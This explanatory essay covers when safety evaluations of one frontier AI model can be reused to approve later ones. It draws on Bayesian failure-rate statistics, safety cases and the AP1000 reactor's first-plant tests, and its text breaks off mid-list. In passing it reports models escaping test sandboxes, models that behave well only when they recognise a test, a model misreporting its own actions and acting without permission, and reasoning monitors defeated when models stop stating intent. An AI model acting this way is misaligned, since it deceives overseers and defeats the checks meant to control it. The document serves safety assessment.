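# Using safety measurements from a first dangerous AI run to approve later ones

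## What it means to reuse a safety measurement

Reusing a safety measurement means relying on a result from one AI model when deciding about a later one. Developers of the most capable models test them for dangerous abilities, and test the protections around them, before training them further or releasing them. These tests are slow and expensive, and new models follow one another within weeks. Regulators of reactors, medicines and aircraft have also had to decide whether to accept reused results, and the European Union now has a rule on this for AI, which exempts "similarly safe or safer" models.

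Suppose a lab has a model that can find unknown flaws in software and use them to break into computers. Staff and outside specialists spend four months testing it. They try to bring out its full skill at attack, watch what it does when left alone with long tasks, look for ways past its filters, and check whether it can get out of the isolated machines it runs on. The lab judges the risk acceptable and releases the model. Six weeks later it has another model, built on the same base, with an extra round of training on programming tasks and access to a web browser. Its scores are slightly higher. The lab could spend another four months testing this one, but two more models would be waiting by the time it finished. Relying on the first model's results instead would mean releasing a system that nobody has properly tested.

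### Runs, reference models and checks

A *run* is one training or deployment of a model, with its own data, settings, tools and safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring it, or cutting it off from the internet. The definition of a run has to be this broad because the model is only one part of what can go wrong. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers divided a realistic deployment inside a company into eleven components, including memory, tool access, monitors and the people who approve the work. Google DeepMind's tests had covered only one of them, the language model. Deploying the same model with a new browser therefore counts as a new run. A *licence* is any permission to train or deploy a model, whether it comes from a law,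 a code or the developer's own rules.

The *first hazardous run* is the first in which the model is capable enough that a failure could cause severe harm. Nobody can measure such a model without taking some of that risk. METR, a group that tests AI models, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that before any release, outsiders can steal the model, employees can misuse it, and the model can pursue goals that nobody gave it, possibly during training. Training is also hard to undo, because even after a company withdraws a model from its service, someone can steal it.

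The *reference model* is the earlier model whose results the lab wants to rely on. It has had a *full assessment*, the complete set of capability, behaviour and safeguard tests that a policy or code requires. The lab would prefer to give the later model a *light check*, a short and cheap set of tests meant to show whether it still resembles the reference model.

How much a model has changed depends partly on when in its training the change happened. *Post-training* is the training after the initial large run, and it shapes both skills and behaviour. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of the model at one point in training. Developers sometimes measure a change by *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Under one developer's framework, a fourfold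 increase triggered new tests. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed edits to such frameworks, reports that the developer later deleted this clause, and the study found no explanation for the deletion. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) suggested measuring change by extra training as a percentage of the original training, or by improvement on important benchmarks. They proposed testing any update that might raise the risk and repeating the whole process for a heavily changed model.

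### Why developers want reuse, and what it risks

Reusing a safety measurement can save time and money. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened the environments in which it trains and tests its models, which brought significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The added monitoring alone used an estimated 20% as much computation as the work it monitored.

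Qualified people are also scarce. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's argument, a published document, for a total of about four person-months. If a new model appeared every six weeks, a three-month review would still be under way when the model's second successor appeared.

Testing itself can also be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet might end with the model doing so. In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026). Each repeat of such a test carries the same risk again, so there is a safety argument for reuse as well as a commercial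 one, at least where the lab would learn little from repeating the test.

The main danger of reuse is that an error in the first assessment spreads to every approval that rests on it. A lab that tests each model afresh has some chance of catching its own mistake. Small changes also add up. If the lab compares each model only with the one just before it, every comparison may look reassuring while the tenth model has little in common with the one that was fully assessed. Comparing each new model with the reference model avoids this problem. As the reviewers of DeepMind's argument point out, a developer spends the months after a safety assessment adding abilities that make the product more useful, including some whose absence the assessment relied on.

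### Four kinds of result

The lab's four months produced several different findings, and they go out of date in different ways.

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone makes it try. Say the lab found that its first model could not take over a company's network unaided, even after special training on worked examples. A successor with more training may manage it. Since capability will probably rise, the lab can allow for the change with a *safety margin*, the distance between the measured result and the level that would be unacceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails at versions much easier than the real task, there is room for some growth in capability. The opposite finding is easier to reuse. Once a lab knows that the first model can break into networks, it can assume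 that the successor can too and apply suitable safeguards without repeating the test.

*Propensity* is what a model tends to do when left to choose. Suppose the first model took a forbidden shortcut in 2 of 1,000 long tasks. The extra round of training might raise or lower that rate, and we can't tell which from a modest gain in skill. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company decided not to release. The model was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month before, and it would continue tasks without asking permission.

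Even an identical score may mean less for the later model. If that model more often recognises that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*), its good conduct in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A safety margin is also much harder to set for propensity than for capability, because there is no agreed scale for measuring how far a model is from behaving badly.

The effect of further training on a safeguard against misuse depends on whether the safeguard is inside the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer with several layers of safeguards. Refusal training is inside the model, so further training can weaken it. Identity checks on new customers are outside the model and work the same way whichever model the customer is trying to reach. The developer pays a team of attackers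 to try to get harmful requests answered, and records how many requests they get answered and how many hours they spend. A separate team tests how hard it is to open a new account after a ban. The developer needs to run this second test only once for a given set of identity checks.

A filter on questions and answers is also outside the model and may well keep working after a change of model, though the lab should check that it still recognises the new model's answers. The estimate of risk does not carry over. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues calculate it by combining the hours an attacker needs with the help the unprotected model would give. If the new model gives better help, each answer the filter misses does more damage, so the lab has to redo the calculation even though the filter works as well as before.

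Containment is the set of barriers that keep the model itself from reaching things it shouldn't. Suppose the first model tried 500 times to leave its isolated machines and failed every time. If the machines haven't changed but the successor is better at finding software flaws, the old result shows only that the machines held against a less skilled model. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it keeps having teams of its strongest models attack its containment, which makes sense if such results stop being valid whenever models become more skilled.

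It matters less for containment results if the successor is more inclined to misbehave than the first model, because a good containment test already has the model try as hard as it can to escape. This is more true of barriers than of monitors. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works better when the model writes down its intention to cheat, and new training can make a model stop writing it down.

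In the example, a light check of the successor's hacking skill would help the lab decide whether it can reuse the capability and containment findings, since both depend on that skill. The identity checks need little attention. The propensity result has the weakest case for reuse, but the lab would want it most if the successor turned out to be strong enough to threaten the containment.

### The inference in three steps

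Anyone who approves a later run on the results of an earlier one is relying on three claims:

1. *Soundness*: the first measurement was right about the reference model.
2. *Likeness*: the later run is like the first in the respects that matter for this result.
3. *Unchanged conditions*: the later run will face the same kinds of users, tasks and attackers, on a similar scale.

Soundness fails if the testers never brought out the reference model's full ability, or if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. Testing the reference model more thoroughly helps with soundness but not with likeness.

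Likeness is hard to establish because the models must be alike "in the respects that matter", and those aren't always known. For identity checks, the relevant respects are few and don't include the model's training, but nobody has a reliable list for propensity. Two models can share a base, a training method and nearly all their data and still differ in the one tendency the lab cares about. A light check can look for differences that somebody thought of beforehand, but it is probably weakest at catching others.

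Conditions can change while the model stays the same. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance. A test run before that discovery would have understated what users could later get the model to do. The number of attackers also grows, and they share methods that work.

Some developers' rules already separate the last two claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which the company repeats its risk assessment if "components are significantly modified" or "operating conditions change", among other triggers. The framework does not define how much modification is significant, and the reviewers found no sign of a safety margin in its capability assessments.

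### Safety cases

A developer can set out all of this in a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have used safety cases for decades. The burden of proof is on the developer, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them.

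Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, for instance less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope, which governs reuse, sets the limits within which the case holds. It should state which changes to the system or its use the case already covers and which require a new version. Their sketch of a case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for extra training equal to 10% of the original training computation. Once the model has used up these allowances, the developer must prepare a new case.

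Writers on safety cases argue that a case must be maintained after approval. Buhl and colleagues call it a "living document" that the developer keeps checking against what happens in use, and updates at set intervals or when something relevant turns up, such as a new way around the safeguards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says this is necessary because retraining, new data and new tools may each change the risk and so invalidate evidence about the earlier system. It recommends comparing each version with the last, using dated evidence that reviewers can trace. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues would approve a system only for a fixed period, reassess it before any extension, and have regulators revoke the approval if new evidence undermined the case.

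Some critics have objected that a developer need only present one convincing safety case, after which "testing can stop". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) replies that in established industries the safety evaluation of a critical system continues after release. Practitioners do teach the method that way, but companies may not follow it. The older literature calls safety cases that people write and then ignore "shelf-ware". Buhl and colleagues also report a more basic criticism, that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write and to review. They found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. OpenAI, which began asking for safety cases before large training runs in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026).

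DeepMind's safety case shows how the scope can go wrong. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. It extended the argument to "immediate successors" within four months. The outside reviewers objected that nothing measurable marked the boundary. A successor might gain the missing abilities in the first month, and the case would still appear to cover it for another three. They asked for limits defined by model version, deployment context and capability, with a list of events that would force a reassessment. They wrote that even a well-made safety case "degrades silently" without such a mechanism.

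## How much a first measurement says about the next run

Suppose a lab gives its first model 1,000 long tasks in which it could take a forbidden shortcut, and the model never takes one. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. A model that took the shortcut in 0.3% of tasks would complete all 1,000 without taking it about 5% of the time, and a model with a higher failure rate would do so less often. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.3%. With no failures in n trials, the bound is about 3/n, so 50 trials without a failure give a bound of about 6%. The exact bound is the failure rate p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

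The lab can use Bayesian statistics to get a best estimate of the failure rate. The lab starts with a *prior*, an assumption about how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, and updates it on the results. Under a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With that prior, the expected failure rate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 clean trials it is about 0.1%, which is also the chance that the next task will go wrong.

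Both formulas assume that the trials are independent, that the failure rate stays fixed, and that the test tasks are representative of those the model will meet in use. Running 50 tasks 20 times each gives less evidence than running 1,000 different tasks once, because a model that handles a task well once will probably do so again.

Even when the assumptions hold, testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who knows only that a system has run for some period without failing. For this observer, the system has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have even odds that a system would last a billion hours, engineers with no other evidence would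 need to watch it run for that long without failing, which would take a single machine more than 100,000 years. A shorter test would be enough only if they already had strong reasons to trust the system. Because of this problem, guidelines in Britain's nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### Carrying the result to a new run

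The lab now trains a successor. Suppose it is 95% sure that the new run has the same 0.1% failure rate as the first, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the extra training changed something important and raised the rate to 10%. The expected rate is then 95% of 0.1% plus 5% of 10%, or about 0.6%. That is about six times the first run's rate, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the runs differ.

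More testing of the first model barely lowers the successor's expected failure rate. After 100,000 clean trials, the first model's expected failure rate would be 0.001%, but the successor's would still be about 0.5%. The 5% chance that the successor has a 10% failure rate contributes 0.5% by itself, and the lab learns nothing from testing the first model about whether the successor is different.

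The answer depends heavily on that 5%, which is invented. If the chance of a difference were 1%, the expected rate would be 0.2%, and if it were 20%, the rate would be about 2%. A lab would have trouble finding the real number. Littlewood and Strigini looked at how engineers might justify this kind of inference for software, and concluded that engineers would need a convincing measure of how similar two products are, but no such measure existed.

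Littlewood and Strigini also considered relying on the developer's record. If a method has produced n acceptable products out of n, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that the next product will be acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A lab whose last six models were all safe enough would still have a one-in-eight chance of failing with the seventh. They thought the assumptions behind even this modest result were probably optimistic, because the new product may not resemble the old ones.

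### Testing the new run

The lab would learn more from fifty trials on the successor than from another 99,000 on the first model. A model that fails 10% of the time has about a 1-in-200 chance of passing fifty trials in a row, while a model like the first has about a 95% chance. If the successor passes all fifty, the chance that it is different from the first falls from 5% to about 0.03%, and its expected failure rate returns to about 0.1%.

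The check works this well only because a 10% failure rate is easy to notice. A changed model that failed only 1% of the time would have a 60% chance of passing the same fifty trials, so a clean result would lower the chance of a difference only from 5% to about 3%. The lab would need more than 550 clean trials to lower that chance as far as fifty do when the failure rate is 10%.

Whether this matters depends on what the lab has to show. The expected failure rate after the fifty trials is only about 0.12%, because the small chance of a 1% rate adds little to the average. But if the lab has promised that the new run fails in fewer than 0.5% of tasks, there is still a 3% chance that the true rate is 1%, which would break the promise. At a million tasks a day, that would be 10,000 failures daily.

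The check cannot catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because such a model passes every trial. Fifty clean trials would even raise the chance that the lab has such a model, from 5% to 5.2%, because an honest model occasionally misbehaves in a test and so is less likely to pass all fifty.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence of similarity

A lab might compare the two runs' scores and look for a significant difference, instead of counting failures on the new run alone. Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show a problem with this comparison. AISI built a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, finished in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude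 Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model a month later, and it finished in 6 of 10.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this unusual if the two checkpoints were equally good. For 3 and 6 out of 10, that probability is about 0.37. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the probability is below 0.05, so this one isn't significant by that standard.

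Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the checkpoints are alike. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the newer checkpoint being about 12 percentage points worse to its being about 60 points better. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment of this size would show a significant difference only about one time in eight. If developers could reuse an assessment whenever a test showed no significant difference, they would therefore have an incentive to test as little as possible.

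Other results suggest that the newer checkpoint really was stronger. Shah quotes AISI as saying that it also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Checkpoints that share a name can also differ widely in capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a "much stronger" April version, although these may not be the two that AISI tested.

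An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The lab first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would regard as harmless, and then assumes that the runs differ by at least that much. It may call them equivalent only if the results make this assumption implausible in both directions, which in practice means that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. With too few trials, the interval is too wide to fit, so the lab gains nothing by testing less.

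If two runs both fail 5% of the time, a test needs roughly 2,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing that their failure rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. A margin of 1 point takes about 8,000 each. If the lab only needs to show that the successor's failure rate is no more than 2 points higher, about 1,500 each is enough.

A 2-point margin is already generous, since it would let failures rise from 5% to 7%. It would be useless for rarer failures. If the first run fails 0.1% of the time, a 2-point margin allows a twentyfold increase, and a 0.1-point margin requires about 17,000 trials of each run. The European Union's rule allows only a "negligible margin of error" between two models' scores, and nobody can work out how many trials that requires without a figure for "negligible".

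Running a few thousand trials may be practical for short questions, but it usually isn't for long tasks. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows attempts at the 32-step attack up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At that length, 2,000 attempts would use 200 billion tokens. Comparing the average number of steps completed can take fewer attempts than comparing complete successes, because partial progress gives more information about each attempt. AISI also recorded this average, which was 22 out of 32 for the first checkpoint.

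### Counting old trials for less

A lab that can't show equivalence might still give the older data some weight. Statisticians do this with data from earlier studies by using a *power prior*, which raises the likelihood of the older data to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of 0.1, the 1,000 clean trials on the first run count as 100, so the successor's expected failure rate is about 1% before its own trials. Fifty clean trials on the successor lower that to about 0.7%. Those fifty trials alone would give 1.9%.

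Choosing the power is as hard as choosing the 5% in the earlier example. If both runs have clean records, almost any choice fits the data. A fixed power also gives too much credit to a very long record. With a power of 0.1, 100,000 clean trials on the first run count as 10,000, and the successor's expected rate falls to 0.01%, even though the lab has learned nothing more about whether the two runs are alike. The lab could prevent this by capping the number of trials it carries over. The earlier calculation needs no cap, because it keeps the chance of a difference separate from the first run's record.

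### Replacing a system with one that should be better

Engineers who replace safety software usually have more reason for confidence than this, because they design the new system to do the same job at least as well. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much that confidence should count in assessing the new system, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Their example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a sensor detects danger. The engineer states how sure she is that the old system's failure rate is below some figure, and how sure she is that the new system is no worse than the old. They then consider every prior that fits these two beliefs and use the one that gives the worst result. She therefore doesn't have to defend a complete prior, most of which she would have to make up.

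Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure rate is about 11%, because the 1% and 10% doubts add up to 11% and, in the worst case, the new system always fails if either doubt is correct. Ten clean trials of the new system reduce the figure to about 0.5%. A system that always fails can't pass a trial, so the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about 10% of the time and passed all ten trials by luck.

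After 1,000 clean trials the figure is just over 0.1%, and more trials can't bring it below 0.1%. She has claimed only that the old system fails at most 0.1% of the time and that the new one is no worse, so both could fail exactly that often. To get a lower figure, she has to know more about the old system, for example that it has a reasonable chance of containing no faults.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that a seemingly cautious shortcut is too optimistic. An engineer who is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one might use her beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. If the old system was very bad, a new one that is just as bad will soon fail a test, but one that is somewhat better could pass the tests and still be worse than she needs. The shortcut makes too little allowance for this second possibility. In one of their examples,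 the worst-case expected failure rate after 100,000 clean trials is about three times what the shortcut would give.

The authors chose their numbers for illustration, and they knew of no case in which anyone had put a figure on their confidence that a new system was no worse than the old one. Their method also assumes that the new system does the same job in the same conditions. That may be true of shutdown software at a single plant, but it is less often true of a new AI model, which developers usually release because it can do things the old one couldn't.

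*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) proves that a clean record for the old system, however long, can raise confidence in an untested new version only up to a limit, which is the assessor's confidence that the change made the system no less safe. If she is 95% sure of that, she can't be more than 95% sure that the new version is acceptable until she tests it. The same limit applies in the lab's calculation, where 100,000 clean trials on the first model left the 5% doubt unchanged.

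The theorem requires her confidence in the change to hold no matter how safe the old version turns out to be. It would hold if engineers left a vehicle as it was and added an independent safety monitor, because the new version could then fail only where the old one would have failed too, unless the design contained a mistake. Often she can rely only on general experience, such as knowing that newer development methods usually produce safer vehicles. A very long clean record for the old vehicle can then reduce her confidence in the new one, because it suggests that the old vehicle is exceptionally safe and so harder to match. In an example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues take from earlier work, confidence in the new version starts to fall after the old one has been used about 500 million times without failure.

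Adding an output filter to an unchanged AI model resembles the case of the added monitor, but retraining does not, because a retrained model can fail on tasks the old one handled well.

### Extending use in stages

A developer can also ask only whether the system will get through the next few months, without making a claim about its long-term failure rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) analyses this approach for self-driving vehicles, which companies often introduce in small numbers before expanding. The calculation starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. Each period without an accident then supports a further period of operation, which the paper calls the "confidence horizon".

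If a company is 92% sure at the start that its vehicles have no such faults, then after two months without an accident it can be 95% sure that the next ten months will also be accident-free. To be 95% sure of only the next two months, it needs to start at 82%. Most of the confidence comes from the company's initial belief, and the accident-free record adds a moderate amount.

The horizon is an amount of use, so it runs out sooner when use grows. If vehicles joined the fleet at a constant rate, the same company's horizon would be about 1.45 times the period since production began, instead of five times. Use of AI services can grow much faster than a fleet of cars. If it doubled every month, the horizon would stay at about two and a half months, no matter how long the clean record became.

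Bishop and colleagues think a high starting probability of having no faults is plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled places such as mines and factories, but not for the complex machine-learning systems that drive cars on public roads. For those systems, a company could start from the belief that the failure rate is below some very small figure, but the predicted failure rate would then never be lower than that figure.

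The method also assumes that the failure rate and the mix of conditions stay the same, and a single accident destroys the confidence built up so far. After an upgrade, a company can count the earlier version's safe operation as the new version's own only if it can convincingly show that the upgrade did not reduce safety. If it can't, a lab that replaces its model every six weeks never has more than six weeks of safe use to build on. The method had not yet been combined with the results on replacement systems, which deal with the case where the company is less than certain that the new version is at least as safe.

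## Reactors: tests done only on the first plant of a design

Westinghouse's AP1000 is a nuclear reactor whose emergency cooling relies on gravity and the natural movement of hot and cold water instead of pumps. According to Power Magazine, six are in operation, four in China and two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Most start-up tests are run at every AP1000, but seven are for the first plant only and two are for the first three plants. Under chapter 14 of the design control document, the reference description of the AP1000, the owner of a later plant must either run these nine tests or justify relying on the earlier results. *Licensing Approach for First Plant Only Tests / First Three Plant Tests*, a set of slides on the licensing options, quotes this rule.

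Engineers had evidence about the AP1000's cooling systems before anyone built the first plant. In *AP1000 Design Certification* (2006), the rule approving the design, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) answered a complaint that the AP1000 depended too heavily on passive systems. The NRC had required tests to show that those systems would perform as the safety analysis predicted, and higher availability for certain active backup systems to compensate for the remaining uncertainty. Some of the test evidence came from the AP600, an earlier and smaller Westinghouse design, so the AP1000 relied on reused results from the start. The first-plant tests check how the new features perform in a complete plant.

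The Chinese, Indian and American regulators reviewed the nine tests in the *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (2021). The report comes from the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), through which national regulators share their work on new reactors. All nine tests succeeded at Sanmen 1 in China, the first AP1000, and the American regulator, the NRC, later let the Vogtle plant rely on all of them.

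| Test | What it examines | Which plants run it | NRC approval for Vogtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage tank heat-up | How the emergency cooling tank warms as it absorbs the reactor's heat | First | 22 January 2019 |
| Reactor internals vibration | How strongly flowing water shakes the structures inside the reactor vessel | First | 22 January 2019 |
| Heated core makeup tanks | How tanks of emergency water flow and drain when hot | First three | 22 January 2019 |
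| Depressurisation blowdown | How the valves that lower the reactor's pressure discharge | First three | 22 October 2019 |
| Natural circulation, emergency heat exchanger | Cooling through the exchanger without pumps, at low power | First | 10 December 2019 |
| Natural circulation, steam generators | Cooling through the steam generators without pumps | First | 10 December 2019 |
| Misaligned control rods | Whether instruments detect a rod out of line with its group | First | 10 December 2019 |
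| Load following | How the reactor responds to changes in electricity demand | First | 10 December 2019 |
| Surge line stratification | Layers of hot and cooler water in the pipe to the pressuriser | First | 2 January 2020 |

### What three of the tests measure

Metal structures inside the reactor vessel hold the fuel and guide water past it. The moving water makes them vibrate, and years of vibration could crack them or shake parts loose. Engineers first calculate how much each part should vibrate, partly using scale models. They then fit sensors to the structures in the first plant and run the pumps at the speeds and in the combinations expected in use, until every critical part has vibrated at least a million times. They compare the largest response at each sensor with the maximum allowed there, and inspect the structures before and after the test. *Request for License Amendment*, which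 Vogtle's operator, Southern Nuclear, sent to the NRC in August 2018, reports that no measurement at Sanmen 1 exceeded its limit.

NRC guidance lets a later plant omit the sensors if its structures have substantially the same arrangement, design, size and operating conditions as the first plant's. The owner must also show that any small differences have no significant effect on the vibration. China's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz and America's at 60. This could have mattered because the frequency of the supply can set the speed of a motor, but at both plants electronic drives supply the reactor pumps at 60 hertz. Southern could therefore conclude that the difference in grid frequency had no effect on the test.

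The tank test measures how well an AP1000 can remove the heat its fuel gives off after the reactor shuts down. Hot water from the reactor can flow through C-shaped tubes inside a large tank and heat the cooler water there. The rate of cooling depends partly on how well the water in the tank mixes, because hot water that stayed around the tubes would slow it. In the first plant, engineers place temperature sensors at several heights and distances from the tubes. They run the cooling system twice, once with the reactor pumps at half speed and once with the pumps off. The plant passes if the tubes remove heat at least as fast as the computer model used in the safety analysis predicts for the same conditions.

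Mixing depends on the volume of the tank, the position of the tubes and the layout of the pipes. Every AP1000 uses the same design for these, and inspectors can check them by taking measurements and comparing them with the drawings. Later plants also repeat both cooling runs, leaving out only the extra sensors in the tank, so operators would still find out if the tubes removed too little heat.

The test that three plants must run covers the core makeup tanks, two tanks of cold water above the reactor core. The water contains boron, which slows the nuclear reaction. When the valves below the tanks open, cold water sinks into the reactor and hot water rises to replace it. If the reactor has lost enough water, steam enters the tanks instead and they drain. The falling water level then triggers valves that lower the reactor's pressure, so the level instruments have to work while hot water drains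 past them. In the test, engineers let the water circulate until the water in the tanks reaches at least 350°F (177°C). They then reheat the reactor, open one pressure-relief path and watch the tanks change from circulating to draining.

Southern gives three reasons for stopping after three plants. The circulation shouldn't vary if each plant checks the resistance of its pipes. Westinghouse had already tested it extensively for certification. And each test uses up one of the five sharp temperature changes that the tanks and nozzles are designed to withstand. Testing also takes time. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) notes that the first three plants need an extra cycle of heating and cooling to fit in the special tests.

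The first real test, at Sanmen 1, also showed that the computer model had predicted too much discharge through the pressure-relief path. Westinghouse adjusted the model, and the new version matched the results from both Sanmen 1 and Sanmen 2. The match at Sanmen 1 is weak evidence because the model had been adjusted to fit that plant, but the match at Sanmen 2 suggests that the correction improved the model. Haiyang 1, the third plant, gave similar results.

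### How Vogtle asked to rely on the Chinese tests

Southern at first intended to run all nine tests at Vogtle. According to MDEP, Southern decided to rely on the Chinese results only after the pre-operational tests in China had finished, although the NRC had told it in 2012 which topics such a request should cover. Southern identified no precedent for the request. It had to show that the Chinese tests were sound and that the plants were alike, which are the first two of the three claims needed to reuse any measurement.

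Southern relied on Westinghouse's records of design changes, which list the plants each change applies to. After the tests, reviewers went through the changes that applied only to the Chinese plants and found none that altered a feature critical to the results. The relevant components for all the plants had also been bought to the same specifications.

To check the test procedures, Southern compared China's quality rules for nuclear plants with the American ones, and used other standards to cover American requirements that the Chinese rules did not directly include. Its staff also compared the procedures line by line with criteria based on NRC inspection guides. They found some inconsistencies but judged that none would affect the results. Two Southern employees watched the core makeup tank test at Sanmen 2, including how the operators handled problems and recorded data.

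The Chinese owners supplied calibration records for the instruments, and they and Westinghouse had walked through the plants before the tests to check the installation. Westinghouse analysed the data with computer codes that the safety analysis already used, and Southern reviewed the reports. The NRC also wanted assurance that translation had not introduced errors. MDEP found that the English documents had remained the controlling versions throughout, and that Westinghouse had increased its contact with the sites after communication problems were identified.

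Southern declined the NRC's 2012 request for a check on the quality programme for building the Chinese plants. It argued that the check was unnecessary because the tests were about how the design behaves, and Westinghouse controlled the design. This argument is weaker than the others, because a badly built plant could give a misleading result about a good design. The agreement between three plants makes that less likely for the core makeup tanks.

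The NRC approved the first request on 22 January 2019, less than six months after receiving it, and removed the conditions in Vogtle's licences that required the three tests. In its notice of the decision, *Crediting Previously Completed First Plant and First Three Plant Tests*, the NRC found no undue risk to public health and safety and no significant decrease in the safety the design provided.

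The NRC looked beyond Southern's summaries before deciding on the four tests it approved in December 2019. Its staff spent more than two months examining records through an online reading room and questioning experts from Westinghouse. *Audit Report for Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (Rankin, 2019) describes their questions. One was about instruments at Haiyang that had been out of calibration, and Southern replied that none of the tests in the request had used them. The staff also looked at an odd reading from a neutron detector during the control rod test. Westinghouse had judged it acceptable, and the NRC agreed.

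### What Vogtle still had to test

The approvals removed a small part of the testing. Under the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, every plant has its own programme of start-up tests. Before loading fuel, the owner must also complete checks known as ITAAC (inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria). The owner completed 398 for Vogtle 3, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step*, and 364 for Vogtle 4, according to NS Energy.

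Several of these checks covered the features that made the Chinese results relevant. For the cooling tank, Southern had to confirm the tank's volume, the height of the heat exchanger and the slope of a pipe. For the core makeup tanks, it had to confirm their volume, measure the resistance of the pipes and drain the tanks cold. An AI developer would like to use checks of this kind. They take little work because the engineers knew in advance which few quantities determine the result.

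In 2019 the NRC stopped requiring Vogtle to measure vibration with sensors on the structures inside each reactor, but Vogtle still had to inspect those structures for damage or loose parts after running the plant hot. An NRC inspection report records this check at Vogtle 4 in 2023. The NRC did not authorise fuel loading there until 28 July 2023, after Southern had completed the whole list, so if an inspection had found that the plant differed from the design, there would still have been time to act before any nuclear reaction took place.

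### How the rules handle changes

No two plants are identical, so American law has to separate changes that an owner can make alone from those that need approval. Part 52 of the NRC's regulations, which covers certified designs, does this by dividing the design description into tiers. Tier 1 contains the most important features and acceptance criteria, and an owner needs both an exemption and a licence amendment to depart from it. Tier 2 contains the supporting detail. Owners may depart from most of it without asking first, but departures from the parts marked "Tier 2*" need NRC approval.

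Leaving out a test can count as a departure. The vibration test was one of Vogtle's Tier 1 acceptance criteria, so Southern needed an exemption to drop it even though the reactor would be exactly the same.

An ordinary Tier 2 departure needs approval if it would affect Tier 1, Tier 2* or the plant's technical specifications, which set its operating limits. It also needs approval if it fails a set of safety criteria. These closely follow a rule called 10 CFR 50.59, which covers changes at older plants and changes outside the certified part of newer ones. In the version that the NRC adopted in 1999, an owner must get approval first if a change would do any of the following:

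- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident already in the plant's safety report would occur;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety would malfunction;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
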